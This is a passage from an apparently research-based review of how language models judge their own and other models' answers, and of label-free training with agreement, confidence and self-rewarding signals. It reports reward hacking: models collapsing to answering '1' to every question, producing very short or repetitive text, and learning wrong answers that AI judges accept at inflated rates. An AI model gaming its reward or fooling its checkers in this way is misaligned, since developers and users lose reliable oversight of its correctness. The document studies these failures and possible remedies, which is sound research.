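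On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs of models drawn from a set of 71 gave the same wrong answer to an average of 60% of the questions that both got wrong. With three wrong options per question, random choice would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Some of the agreement may therefore come from plausible wrong options that would mislead any test-taker, rather than from anything peculiar to language models. Mistakes in the answer key also raise the measured agreement, because two models that both give the right answer are then counted as agreeing on an error.

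When a judge first answers the question itself and accepts only matching answers, these figures determine its false-accept rate. Suppose the judge solves 40% of the questions that the producer got wrong. It gets the other 60% wrong, and at the HELM agreement rate it picks the producer's answer on 60% of those, so it accepts 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the wrong answers. It would accept 20% if its mistakes were random, and 60% if they were identical to the producer's.

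Choosing a model from another company removes only part of the overlap. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions that both got wrong. Sharing a company added 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 8. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often, while sharing a company added only 2 points. Company names can also be a poor guide to how similar two models are. One model from Google and one from Writer, a company with no publicly stated link to Google, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

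Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also takes account of how confident the models are. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the probability that two models give the same answer if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Let $c_{\text{exp}}$ be the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly. Their measure, CAPA, is

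$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For example, two models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 52% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, $\kappa$ is 0.28/0.48, or about 0.58. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 academic questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this reflects accuracy, because good models resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the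 same family, as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model got 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model got 51%.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. But the data may not require such a preference. A judge that compares each answer with its own will accept errors it would also make and reject right answers it would have missed, so its scores will rise with similarity even if it doesn't favor similar models. This explanation matches the simplest reading of the medical results.

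The overlap also appears to grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and found that models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even when only models from different developers were compared. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current ones. However, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found heavy overlap on specialised material, with models that failed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

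In the Colombian test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This comparison slightly favors the single model, because a developer needs marked answers to find out which model is best. Even so, a large panel can contain the right answer almost every time and still fail to select it by majority vote, as the theory of correlated checks would predict.

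### How far a different judge helps

Lu and colleagues compared the gains from having a model judge its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Their study covered 37 models and nine benchmarks in maths, logic, science and general knowledge. Self-verification produced the smallest gains, judging within a family produced slightly larger ones, and judging across families had the greatest potential. The gain was smaller when the judge's answers were more like those of the model it judged.

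Models that were more accurate at solving problems accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Lu and colleagues suspect that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a second check to find. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", which appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. Such phrases are a rough sign of checking, since a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything.

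Some of the advantage of judging across families may arise because more of the judged answers are wrong, which leaves more room for improvement. In the earlier filtering example, the same judge produced a larger verifier gain on the harder task, where more of the answers were wrong. When a strong model judges itself, most of the answers are right, but when it judges other families, some of the answers come from weaker models. The false-accept rates are better evidence of a real difference, but they can also be affected, because a strong model's remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

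Jin and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because every judge assessed the same wrong answers. In their balanced sample, each judge accepted 6 to 36 percentage points more of its own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers, with an average difference of about 18 points. Having another of these models check the answers, instead of the model that produced them, would therefore reduce the false-accept rate from about 71% to very roughly 53%. A different judge with similar training and the same difficulty interpreting the images still accepts about half of the errors. Training a model to produce answers that one judge accepts can further reduce the benefit of switching judges, because other judges may also accept the errors it learns to make.

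## Training runs that reward confidence or agreement

Confidence and agreement rewards use a model's judgment of its own answers over thousands of updates, without ever asking for a verdict. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe the agreement version. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program draws 16 maths problems, and the model writes 32 solutions to each.
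2. The program extracts the final answer from every solution and finds the most common one, $\hat a$. Solutions with no readable answer don't count in the vote.
3. Each solution $y$ with final answer $a(y)$ receives the agreement reward

$$r_{\text{agree}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(y) = \hat a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

4. The program compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other 31. It then updates the model to make solutions with a positive difference more likely and the rest less likely.

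The updated model both answers and votes in the next step. If 20 of the 32 solutions agree, each of those 20 has a difference of 1 − 19/31, or about 0.39, and each of the other 12 has a difference of −20/31, or about −0.65. If all 32 agree, every difference is zero and the problem no longer changes the model, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

A confidence reward skips the vote and uses the model's own probabilities. For a solution of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, two common versions are

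$$r_{\text{prob}}(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad r_{\text{avg}}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t.$$

One confidence reward is the probability the model assigns to its whole solution. Another is the average log-probability of the solution's tokens, which He and colleagues call trajectory-level entropy. Two others use the model's probabilities for every possible next token, not only the one it wrote. Token-level entropy penalizes the model for spreading probability over many tokens, and self-certainty rewards it for assigning probabilities that are further from equal.

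### One answer for every question

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model, separately on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. With each set, agreement training raised accuracy to a peak of roughly double the model's original accuracy. For two of the sets, this was about the same as the peak from training on the true answers. The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and was harder for the model. With this set, accuracy first rose about as fast as with true answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Accuracy continued to improve when the model was trained on true answers, and the peak from agreement training was about 75% of the final accuracy from true answers. Each step used 16 problems, so the decline began before the model had seen every problem once.

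As accuracy fell, the agreement reward jumped and the model's outputs suddenly diverged from the original model's. After 1,200 steps, the model wrote incoherent text followed by the final answer 1, whatever the question. One complete response was the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. Giving the same answer every time earns the maximum reward because every sample matches the majority.

The sharpening theorem doesn't predict this outcome. It assumes that each question's most common answer stays the same, so the model would settle on a separate answer to each question, and many of those answers would be right. The collapsed model instead gave one answer to nearly every question. Shafayat and colleagues argue that giving the same answer everywhere can be easier to learn than solving the problems, and both earn the same reward. A model can exploit a badly weighted calibration reward in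 a similar way, by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also reports a collapse in accuracy under majority voting.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller and newer model, on DAPO. Early in the run, agreement training matched or beat training on true answers. Later the reward continued to rise while accuracy fell. They then varied the settings one at a time to see whether poor tuning was to blame:

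- More samples per problem brought the collapse forward. It came within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but not during one pass through the data with eight or fewer. A larger vote identifies the model's favourite answer more reliably, which also speeds up sharpening.
- Splitting each batch into many small updates led to collapse within 20 steps, because most updates then used samples and rewards from an outdated version of the model.
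- A penalty for moving away from the starting model delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

With the most stable combination of settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. He et al. conclude that all such methods eventually collapse and that tuning changes only the timing. Their results for self-certainty don't quite fit this, because accuracy stayed steady whatever the number of samples, although it improved little. A more cautious conclusion is that none of the settings they tried gave a large gain that lasted.

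### Short answers and repetition

He and colleagues compared five rewards on the same model and problems, with separate tuning for each.

| Reward | What earns a high score | What happened during training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Matching the most common final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from equal | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
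| Average log-probability | A high average over the tokens | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Little spread in next-token probabilities | Repetitive text |

The formulas explain the last three results. Under the probability reward, a 100-token derivation with a probability of 0.99 per token scores about 0.37, while a five-token answer with a probability of 0.90 per token scores about 0.59. The model therefore gets a higher reward by leaving out the reasoning.

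Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes the advantage of short answers but rewards padding. Suppose a 100-token solution has a probability of 0.90 per token, for an average of −0.105. If the model then repeats a phrase for 400 more tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, the average rises to −0.022. The score is now much closer to its maximum of zero, though the solution is no better. He and colleagues suggest that adjusting the probability reward for length would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. One adjustment they name is the average log-probability, but that reward produced repetition in their own comparison, so using it would probably replace the bias towards short answers with repetition.

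The agreement reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can't raise it just by shortening or padding its reasoning, which may be why agreement training lasted longer. But it can also end in nonsense, as it did in the DAPO run, because the reasoning before the answer doesn't count toward the reward.

### Training on one problem at a time

To see the effect on individual problems, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 maths problems, one per run, using the average log-probability as the reward. Each run made 100 passes over its problem with eight samples per pass. In 22 of the runs, training made the model more confident in its first-choice answer without changing whether that answer was correct. Of the other three runs, two changed a wrong answer to a right one and one did the reverse.

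The outcome depended mostly on whether the highest-scoring of the eight samples was right. In the two runs that improved, the model's first-choice answer was wrong, but its most confident sample was usually right. Training then moved the model towards a solution it could already produce, which is how sharpening should help according to Huang and colleagues' theory.

Sharpening on one problem also affected others. He et al. trained a model separately on each of six problems for which its most confident sample was mostly wrong. Its answers to two problems outside training changed from wrong to right, even as it grew more confident in its mistakes on the training problem. These two had also improved when the model trained on them directly. Its confidence already favoured the right answers there, so almost any sharpening might have been enough to correct them. Testing problems on which confidence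 favoured a wrong answer would have shown whether training on mistakes also makes answers to other problems worse.

A larger test used 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its samples. After 100 training steps, the most common answer was still wrong for all 32, but accuracy on two sets of competition problems had improved.

The measurements in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offer one explanation. At practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem comes from that problem's own samples, because all the problems update the same parameters. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the true labels barely changed the direction of an update. Flipping the same share on the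 longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones did change it, because the errors then pushed the same way instead of cancelling out. Answering 1 to every question is also an error that many problems share, so cancellation could protect the early stages of a run and still fail to prevent a collapse.

Some of the gain may have little to do with the votes. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes much of the early improvement to learning the expected answer format, which a model can also learn from wrong answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that random or deliberately incorrect rewards have sometimes worked as well as true ones. Improvement after training on wrong majority answers is therefore weak evidence that those answers contained useful information, unless a run with random rewards improves less.

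### Why small sets of problems are safer

Whether a run collapses depends heavily on how many different problems it uses. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO, with every run lasting 600 steps of 32 problems each. The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest subset and about once in the largest. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. When the smaller runs were repeated with three random seeds, the 32-problem run never collapsed and the 512-problem run collapsed every time.

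They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes, whereas a large set pushes it towards a general strategy. The 32-problem run did stay closer to the original model, with about half the KL divergence of the 512-problem run. Shafayat and colleagues propose that when there are only a few problems, the model soon gives the same answer to each one every time, so the reward differences fall to zero and learning stops. The two explanations are compatible. The second follows directly from the update rule and implies that these runs are stable largely because the model has little left to learn from.

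This makes agreement training better suited to test-time training, in which a developer trains the model on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. He et al. trained on the 40 problems of one competition set, and accuracy improved on those problems and on a second set without a collapse. Shafayat et al. also saw no collapse when training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

The relevant baseline is a majority vote among the original model's answers, which needs no further training. Shafayat and colleagues found only limited gains over that vote, though the gains were larger on larger test sets. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites a much larger gain from the original work on test-time reinforcement learning, where training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority-vote accuracy on 500 maths problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, the average accuracy of single answers was also higher than that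 of the original majority vote, so the model had done more than learn to repeat its earlier votes.

### Measuring the self-confirming loop

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, break the reward's errors into three measures. (This is a different group from the Tan and colleagues who studied calibration rewards.) Let $r_i$ be the reward that sample $i$ receives, $r_i^*$ the reward it would get from an answer key, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward based only on the votes of the model that wrote it. For $G$ samples, the first two measures are

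$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^*|, \qquad \text{self-feedback} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i - \tilde r_i|.$$

Noise is the average error in the reward. Self-feedback is 1 when the reward depends only on the model's own votes, as it does in ordinary agreement training. The third measure shows whether the errors mostly reward wrong answers or mostly penalize right ones:

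$$\text{symmetry bias} = \frac{\text{under-reward}}{\text{over-reward}} - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Under-reward is the average amount by which rewards are too low, over-reward is the average amount by which they are too high, and $p$ is the share of samples that are right. If errors are equally common among right and wrong samples, the two fractions are equal and the bias is zero. A negative bias means that training disproportionately rewards wrong answers.

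For example, suppose a model answers two questions 16 times each. On the first, 14 samples are right, so the majority is right and every reward is correct. On the second, ten samples give the same wrong answer, four are right, and two give other wrong answers. The ten receive a reward they shouldn't, and the four right ones receive nothing. Over all 32 samples the noise is 14/32, or 0.44. The symmetry bias is 4/10 − 18/14, or about −0.89, a strong tilt towards rewarding mistakes. (The tilt appears only when questions are pooled. On the second question alone, the bias is slightly positive, at 4/10 − 4/12.)

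Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with true rewards, then corrupted those rewards in controlled ways to test each kind of error separately. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same level of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding reward from right ones. Strong self-feedback helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. In their ordinary runs, which rewarded agreement, noise grew over time and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

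Their remedy, RLER, trains two models together and pools their votes, so that neither model's confidence determines the reward alone. A sample's reward is

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha\,h,$$

where $s$ is the share of pooled samples with the same answer, $h$ is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other, and $\alpha$ is the pair's combined confidence in the most common answer. When $\alpha$ is low, a minority answer can still earn some reward, and the program also trains on fewer of the majority samples. Afterwards the developer merges the two models' parameters into one model, which costs no more to run.

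The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on DAPO, averaged over six sets of competition and other maths problems.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy (%) | Right at least once in 8 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Agreement | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Share of votes | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Self-certainty | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| Co-rewarding (agreement across rephrased questions) | 35.3 | 51.2 |
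| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

Tan and colleagues describe RLER as 6.2% better than the best earlier method and within 3.6% of training on true answers. These percentages are relative; the absolute differences are 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points. RLER improved on the untrained model 89% as much as training on true answers did, compared with 73% for co-rewarding and 55% for plain agreement. Most of its lead over co-rewarding came from two sets of AMC competition problems, one with only 40 problems, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

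All the label-free methods in the table raised average accuracy but reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts, as one would expect from sharpening. A developer who can check answers externally and retry up to eight times would therefore solve fewer problems after this training. The higher average matters more for a user who sees only one answer.

RLER weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. On questions where the pooled vote was wrong, RLER's sample selection lowered the noise from 65.5% to 50.5%, so about half of the reward signal was still wrong. Like any panel, the pair also can't correct a mistake that both models make.

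### Early stopping and other ways to avoid collapse

The most direct remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used the true answers to find the training step at which accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping there preserved most of the gain on each.

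This works because the collapse is large and affects every kind of maths problem at about the same time. With one attempt per problem and an accuracy near 30%, a set of this size measures accuracy to within about 7 percentage points. That is enough to detect a collapse, but it could miss a slow decline or growing errors in a topic the labelled problems don't cover. Early stopping also can only keep the accuracy already reached, so on DAPO the model still ends up much less accurate than one trained on true answers.

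Labelled problems can also be used for training. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with correct answers to only eight problems, and its accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems rose by 29.7 percentage points before its training reward levelled off. At the same step, a run with 2,048 labelled problems did no better on the maths tests. For a model like this, 170 labelled problems might be more useful as training data than as a warning system. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 10.8 points from eight problems and needed at least 512 to generalise well. Choosing the problems also took extra marking, because Rahman and colleagues first removed those that a model always or never solved in 16 attempts.

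Two of the remedies that Shafayat and colleagues tested need no outside labels. In the first, the program takes one vote among the original model's answers to each problem and keeps the winning answer as a fixed label for the whole run. Answering 1 to everything then earns almost no reward, because the labels no longer change with the model. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated votes and about as accurate, but wrong labels are never corrected.

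The second remedy trains the model only on the one-third of problems where the original model's samples agree most. This prevented collapse for three passes through the data and gave accuracy comparable to training on the whole set with true answers. The subset has thousands of problems, far more than the 512 in the random samples that caused collapse for He and colleagues, so the number of problems isn't the only factor. On a similar subset chosen using the true answers, the agreement reward quickly rose to about 0.9, leaving the model little to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues accept that collapse could still happen in a longer run. The selection also favours problems the model already answers consistently, so it does little for those where the model most needs help.

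### Larger models and other subjects

The largest model in any of these runs had 14 billion parameters. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with the agreement reward, and it collapsed on DAPO, stayed stable on the easier MATH set, and gave mixed results on old AIME problems. In both pairs of models compared by He and colleagues, the larger one collapsed sooner. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based maths model collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter version. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect that size alone prevents collapse.

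Earlier training seems to matter more. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, received the correct reward on more than 80% of its samples throughout a run. For the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B, that share fell almost to zero by step 200. He and colleagues propose using the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on true answers. The two were strongly related across seven models, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. Their version of the test requires an answer key, although they say it doesn't, because they define collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of rewards match those from the key.

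There is less evidence outside mathematics. Rahman and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on maths, science questions and graph puzzles. Label-free rewards improved Qwen models on maths and science, which their earlier training had covered well, but not on the graph puzzles. Llama models failed to generalise in all three areas. The runs still relied on some labels, because the researchers had used known answers to remove problems that were too easy or too hard. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model could also learn from label-free rewards if it was first trained on more maths text and on written reasoning, but not if it was trained on final solutions without the reasoning.

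Tan and colleagues also report that RLER kept its advantage when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions from the web and tested it on academic subjects. All these tasks have short answers that a program can compare. No two sampled essays or designs match exactly, so a program needs another way to decide which ones agree. Some methods group answers by meaning, which adds another judgment that can be wrong. Confidence rewards can score any text, but they are the rewards that produced very short answers and repetition.

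## Training runs that use the model's own verdicts or select data by them

A developer can ask the model whether its answer is right and train on the reply, instead of rewarding agreement or confidence. This also works for essays and advice, and the reply can draw on anything the model detects on a second reading. But every update changes how the model judges answers as well as how it writes them, because both use the same parameters.

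### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set out the best-known version of this loop, using Llama 2 70B. They first trained the model on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and on 1,630 examples of grading, which they kept only if the grades ranked responses as people had. Each later round had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions.
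2. The current model writes four responses to each.
3. The current model grades every response from 0 to 5, three times, and the program averages the grades.
4. The program pairs the highest-graded response with the lowest-graded one, drops ties, and trains the model on the pairs.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, it minimises

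$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from Yeh and colleagues' correction, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of the round, and $\beta$ again sets how strongly training holds the model to it. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The grades themselves don't appear in the formula. A pair with grades of 3.3 and 3.0 therefore starts with the same weight as a pair with grades of 5 and 1.

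The grading instructions award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. None of these criteria is directly about whether the response is true, so the grade is only partly a judgment of correctness.

Yuan and colleagues mostly used GPT-4 to evaluate the results. In comparisons on 256 instructions, GPT-4 preferred the model after one round of self-rewarding to its predecessor in 55.5% of cases, and the predecessor in 11.7%. The next round brought a similar gain. The researchers also compared responses to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and they also favored the later models.

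Results on tests with answer keys were different. The table shows these scores alongside the share of responses that GPT-4 preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's on a public set of instructions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Preferred to GPT-4 Turbo | School maths (GSM8K) | School science (ARC-Challenge) | Factual questions (NQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 9.9 | 60.3 | 57.5 | 35.5 |
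| After one round | 15.4 | 59.3 | 54.5 | 33.1 |
| After two rounds | 20.4 | 57.7 | 53.1 | 31.9 |

GPT-4 preferred the model's responses twice as often as before, while the model's accuracy fell slightly on all three tests, remaining at about 69% on MMLU. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training instructions had little to do with these tests, which could reasonably explain a small decline. GPT-4 and a few people preferred the new responses, but this doesn't show that the responses were more often correct. The average response also more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer responses tend to be estimated to be better. If both the training judge and GPT-4 favour long answers, comparisons by GPT-4 can't be used to detect that the model has learned to exploit this preference.

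The model became a somewhat better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of responses rose from 65.1% to 78.7% when it trained on the grading examples, and to 81.7% over the two self-rewarding rounds. Most of the improvement therefore came from human rankings, before those rounds began. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) claims, citing this work, that such methods do poorly on mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead.

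### When the judge changes with the model

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the same recipe on four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from a safety dataset, and GPT-5 judged which answers were acceptable. After three rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's share of acceptable answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%, but Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts agreed with GPT-5's on 84.8% of its own answers, and Llama-3.2-3B's on 71.8%.

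To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers flipped a controlled share of the larger model's verdicts. With agreement lowered to 80.6%, the model barely changed over three rounds. At 72.1%, its share of acceptable answers fell by 13.3 percentage points. When the researchers instead corrected wrong verdicts, the share rose to 95.6%, higher than with the model's own verdicts.

Comparing two runs separated the harm done by the bad labels from the harm done by the loop. In one run the model kept judging its own answers, and in the other a frozen copy judged them. The first update, at 72.1% agreement, was the same in both and lowered the score by only about half a point. Over the next two rounds, the model that judged itself lost another 12.8 points, while the one with the frozen judge lost 0.1. Training on wrong verdicts had made the self-judging model a worse judge, and it then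 labeled the data for the next round.

The agreement figures depend on how many answers are acceptable. A judge that accepted everything would have agreed with GPT-5 on 89.9% of the larger model's answers, more than the real judge did, but it would have been useless for training because no answer would score higher than another. As Song and colleagues' formula implies, a judge's usefulness for training depends on whether its verdicts separate better from worse answers to the same question. A developer therefore can't assume that about 80% agreement is safe on other tasks. GPT-5 also makes errors, and it may share some of them with the models it marked.

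### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In Zhou's experiments, each maths problem has one numerical answer, so a program can count the false acceptances. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 problems from GSM8K and judged them. The program then paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same problem and trained the model on these pairs by DPO. Zhou turned off reasoning and had the model return only a final answer and a trace of its working, which kept its accuracy low on problems it could mostly solve with reasoning on.

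On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% before training to 94% after it, on average over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The share of accepted answers that were right fell from about 28% to about 21%, so after training, filtering by the judge's verdict barely improved accuracy. In longer runs of five rounds, the judge continued to accept about 90% of answers while accuracy stayed roughly flat.

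The rates that Zhou reports allow a rough estimate of what the model was learning from. At the start, the judge accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. If accepted and rejected answers pair up at random, the training data look like this:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 27% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 70% |
| Wrong | Right | 2% |
| Right | Right | 1% |

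Very few pairs rank a wrong answer above a right one, but in most pairs both answers are wrong. (The true shares will differ, because in the real data both answers in a pair come from the same problem.) When both are wrong, the preferred answer differs mainly in having convinced the judge, so training on these pairs makes convincing mistakes more likely. In the next round, the model produces more of them, the judge accepts more of them, and they become the preferred answers again.

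When a developer discards the rejected answers and trains the model to copy the rest, the training teaches it to imitate any wrong answers that were accepted, but does not push it away from less convincing mistakes. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers also pushes the model away from the rejected answer, even when that answer is no more wrong than the preferred one.

The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were neatly laid out but had arithmetic mistakes. They were shorter on average than the wrong answers it accepted before training, so padding doesn't explain why it accepted them.

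To test whether DPO itself inflated the judge's pass rate, Zhou did a control run with the same algorithm and data but chose the preferred answers by exact match with the known answer. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. In the matching run with the judge's verdicts, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy did not improve. The verdicts therefore caused the inflation. The small gain in the control run also shows that this brief training could have taught the model little in any case.

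### Other judges accept many of the same errors

Zhou then had other models, which had taken no part in the training, judge the answers from before and after it. The table gives results from one of the three runs, as percentages.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Right answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65 | 91 | 97 |
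| Qwen3-8B | 59 | 83 | 94 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 | 93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 | 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 | 65 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, unanimous | 44 | 55 | 64 |

Every judge, including those from Google and Meta, accepted more wrong answers after training. Even when all three had to agree, a panel of three model families accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers over three runs, and 55% in the run most favourable to the panel.

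Even if the three judges had made independent mistakes at their individual rates, they would still have unanimously accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training, so correlated errors explain only part of the panel's failure. Two of the judges each accepted more than 90% of the wrong answers and so added almost nothing to the verdict of the third judge, Llama. Llama rejected many wrong answers partly because it rejected many answers in general, including 35% of the right ones. A panel of better judges might do better, although Zhou's proof would still apply to wrong answers that every judge accepts.

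When the model trained on answers that all three judges on the panel accepted, the share of its wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%, while its accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers after this training, up from 56%. A developer who uses a second judge to audit training should therefore keep it out of the reward, but even then can't assume that it will detect the new errors.

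### When the gap is small

Zhou's paper is a single-author preprint, and its models have at most 14 billion parameters. The main result also depends on the model's low accuracy, which Zhou produced by suppressing its reasoning. When Qwen3-4B was allowed to reason, it solved 84% of a related set of maths problems, and the gap after training was only 8.6 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, where the model started at 89% accuracy, the judge's pass rate ended slightly below the model's accuracy.

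A small gap does not mean that the judge had become reliable, however. In the run with reasoning, it still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. There were simply few wrong answers to accept. For a user who acts on one of those answers, the judge's approval is worth little. (This result comes from a single run.)

The outcome also varied between runs of the same experiment. Zhou repeated the training five times with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge. In three runs the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no change in accuracy, and in two runs it did not rise. A single run without such a rise is therefore poor evidence that a training recipe is safe. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, which fits with this judge accepting only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start.

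Low accuracy can arise without any suppression. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning freely, wrote programs for recent coding problems and got about 30% of them right. Before any training, its own verdicts overstated that rate by 27.5 percentage points. Zhou then drew 16 programs for each problem and selected one that the judge accepted. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true rate by 20 points with one draw and by 59 points with 16, while the share of selected programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Selection alone can exploit a judge's errors, because each extra draw is another chance to produce a wrong program that the judge accepts.

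### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to be careful helped only a little. Zhou instructed it to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if uncertain, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers from the trained model. Commit-first judging worked. The judge could still see the candidate answer, but it had to write "My answer:" and a number before comparing, and the program accepted the candidate only if the two matched. The false-accept rate fell to 1.2%, which is about one wrong answer in the sample of 128 problems. A larger test on all 1,319 problems, with the candidate hidden from the judge, gave nearly the same false-accept rate, and the judge accepted 97% of right answers.

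This works because such a judge can accept a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake itself. Qwen3-4B made few mistakes, solving 93% of the problems on its own.

Zhou attributes the improvement to removing the candidate's influence on the judge, but the amount of reasoning may matter just as much. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens for its whole verdict. In the runs with Gemma, the judge that solved the problems had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning turned on. The commit-first judge almost certainly reasoned at some length too, since it committed to the right answer 97% of the time, while the same model without reasoning solved only about 30% of these problems. Allowing both judges the same amount of reasoning would show how much of the improvement comes from committing first.

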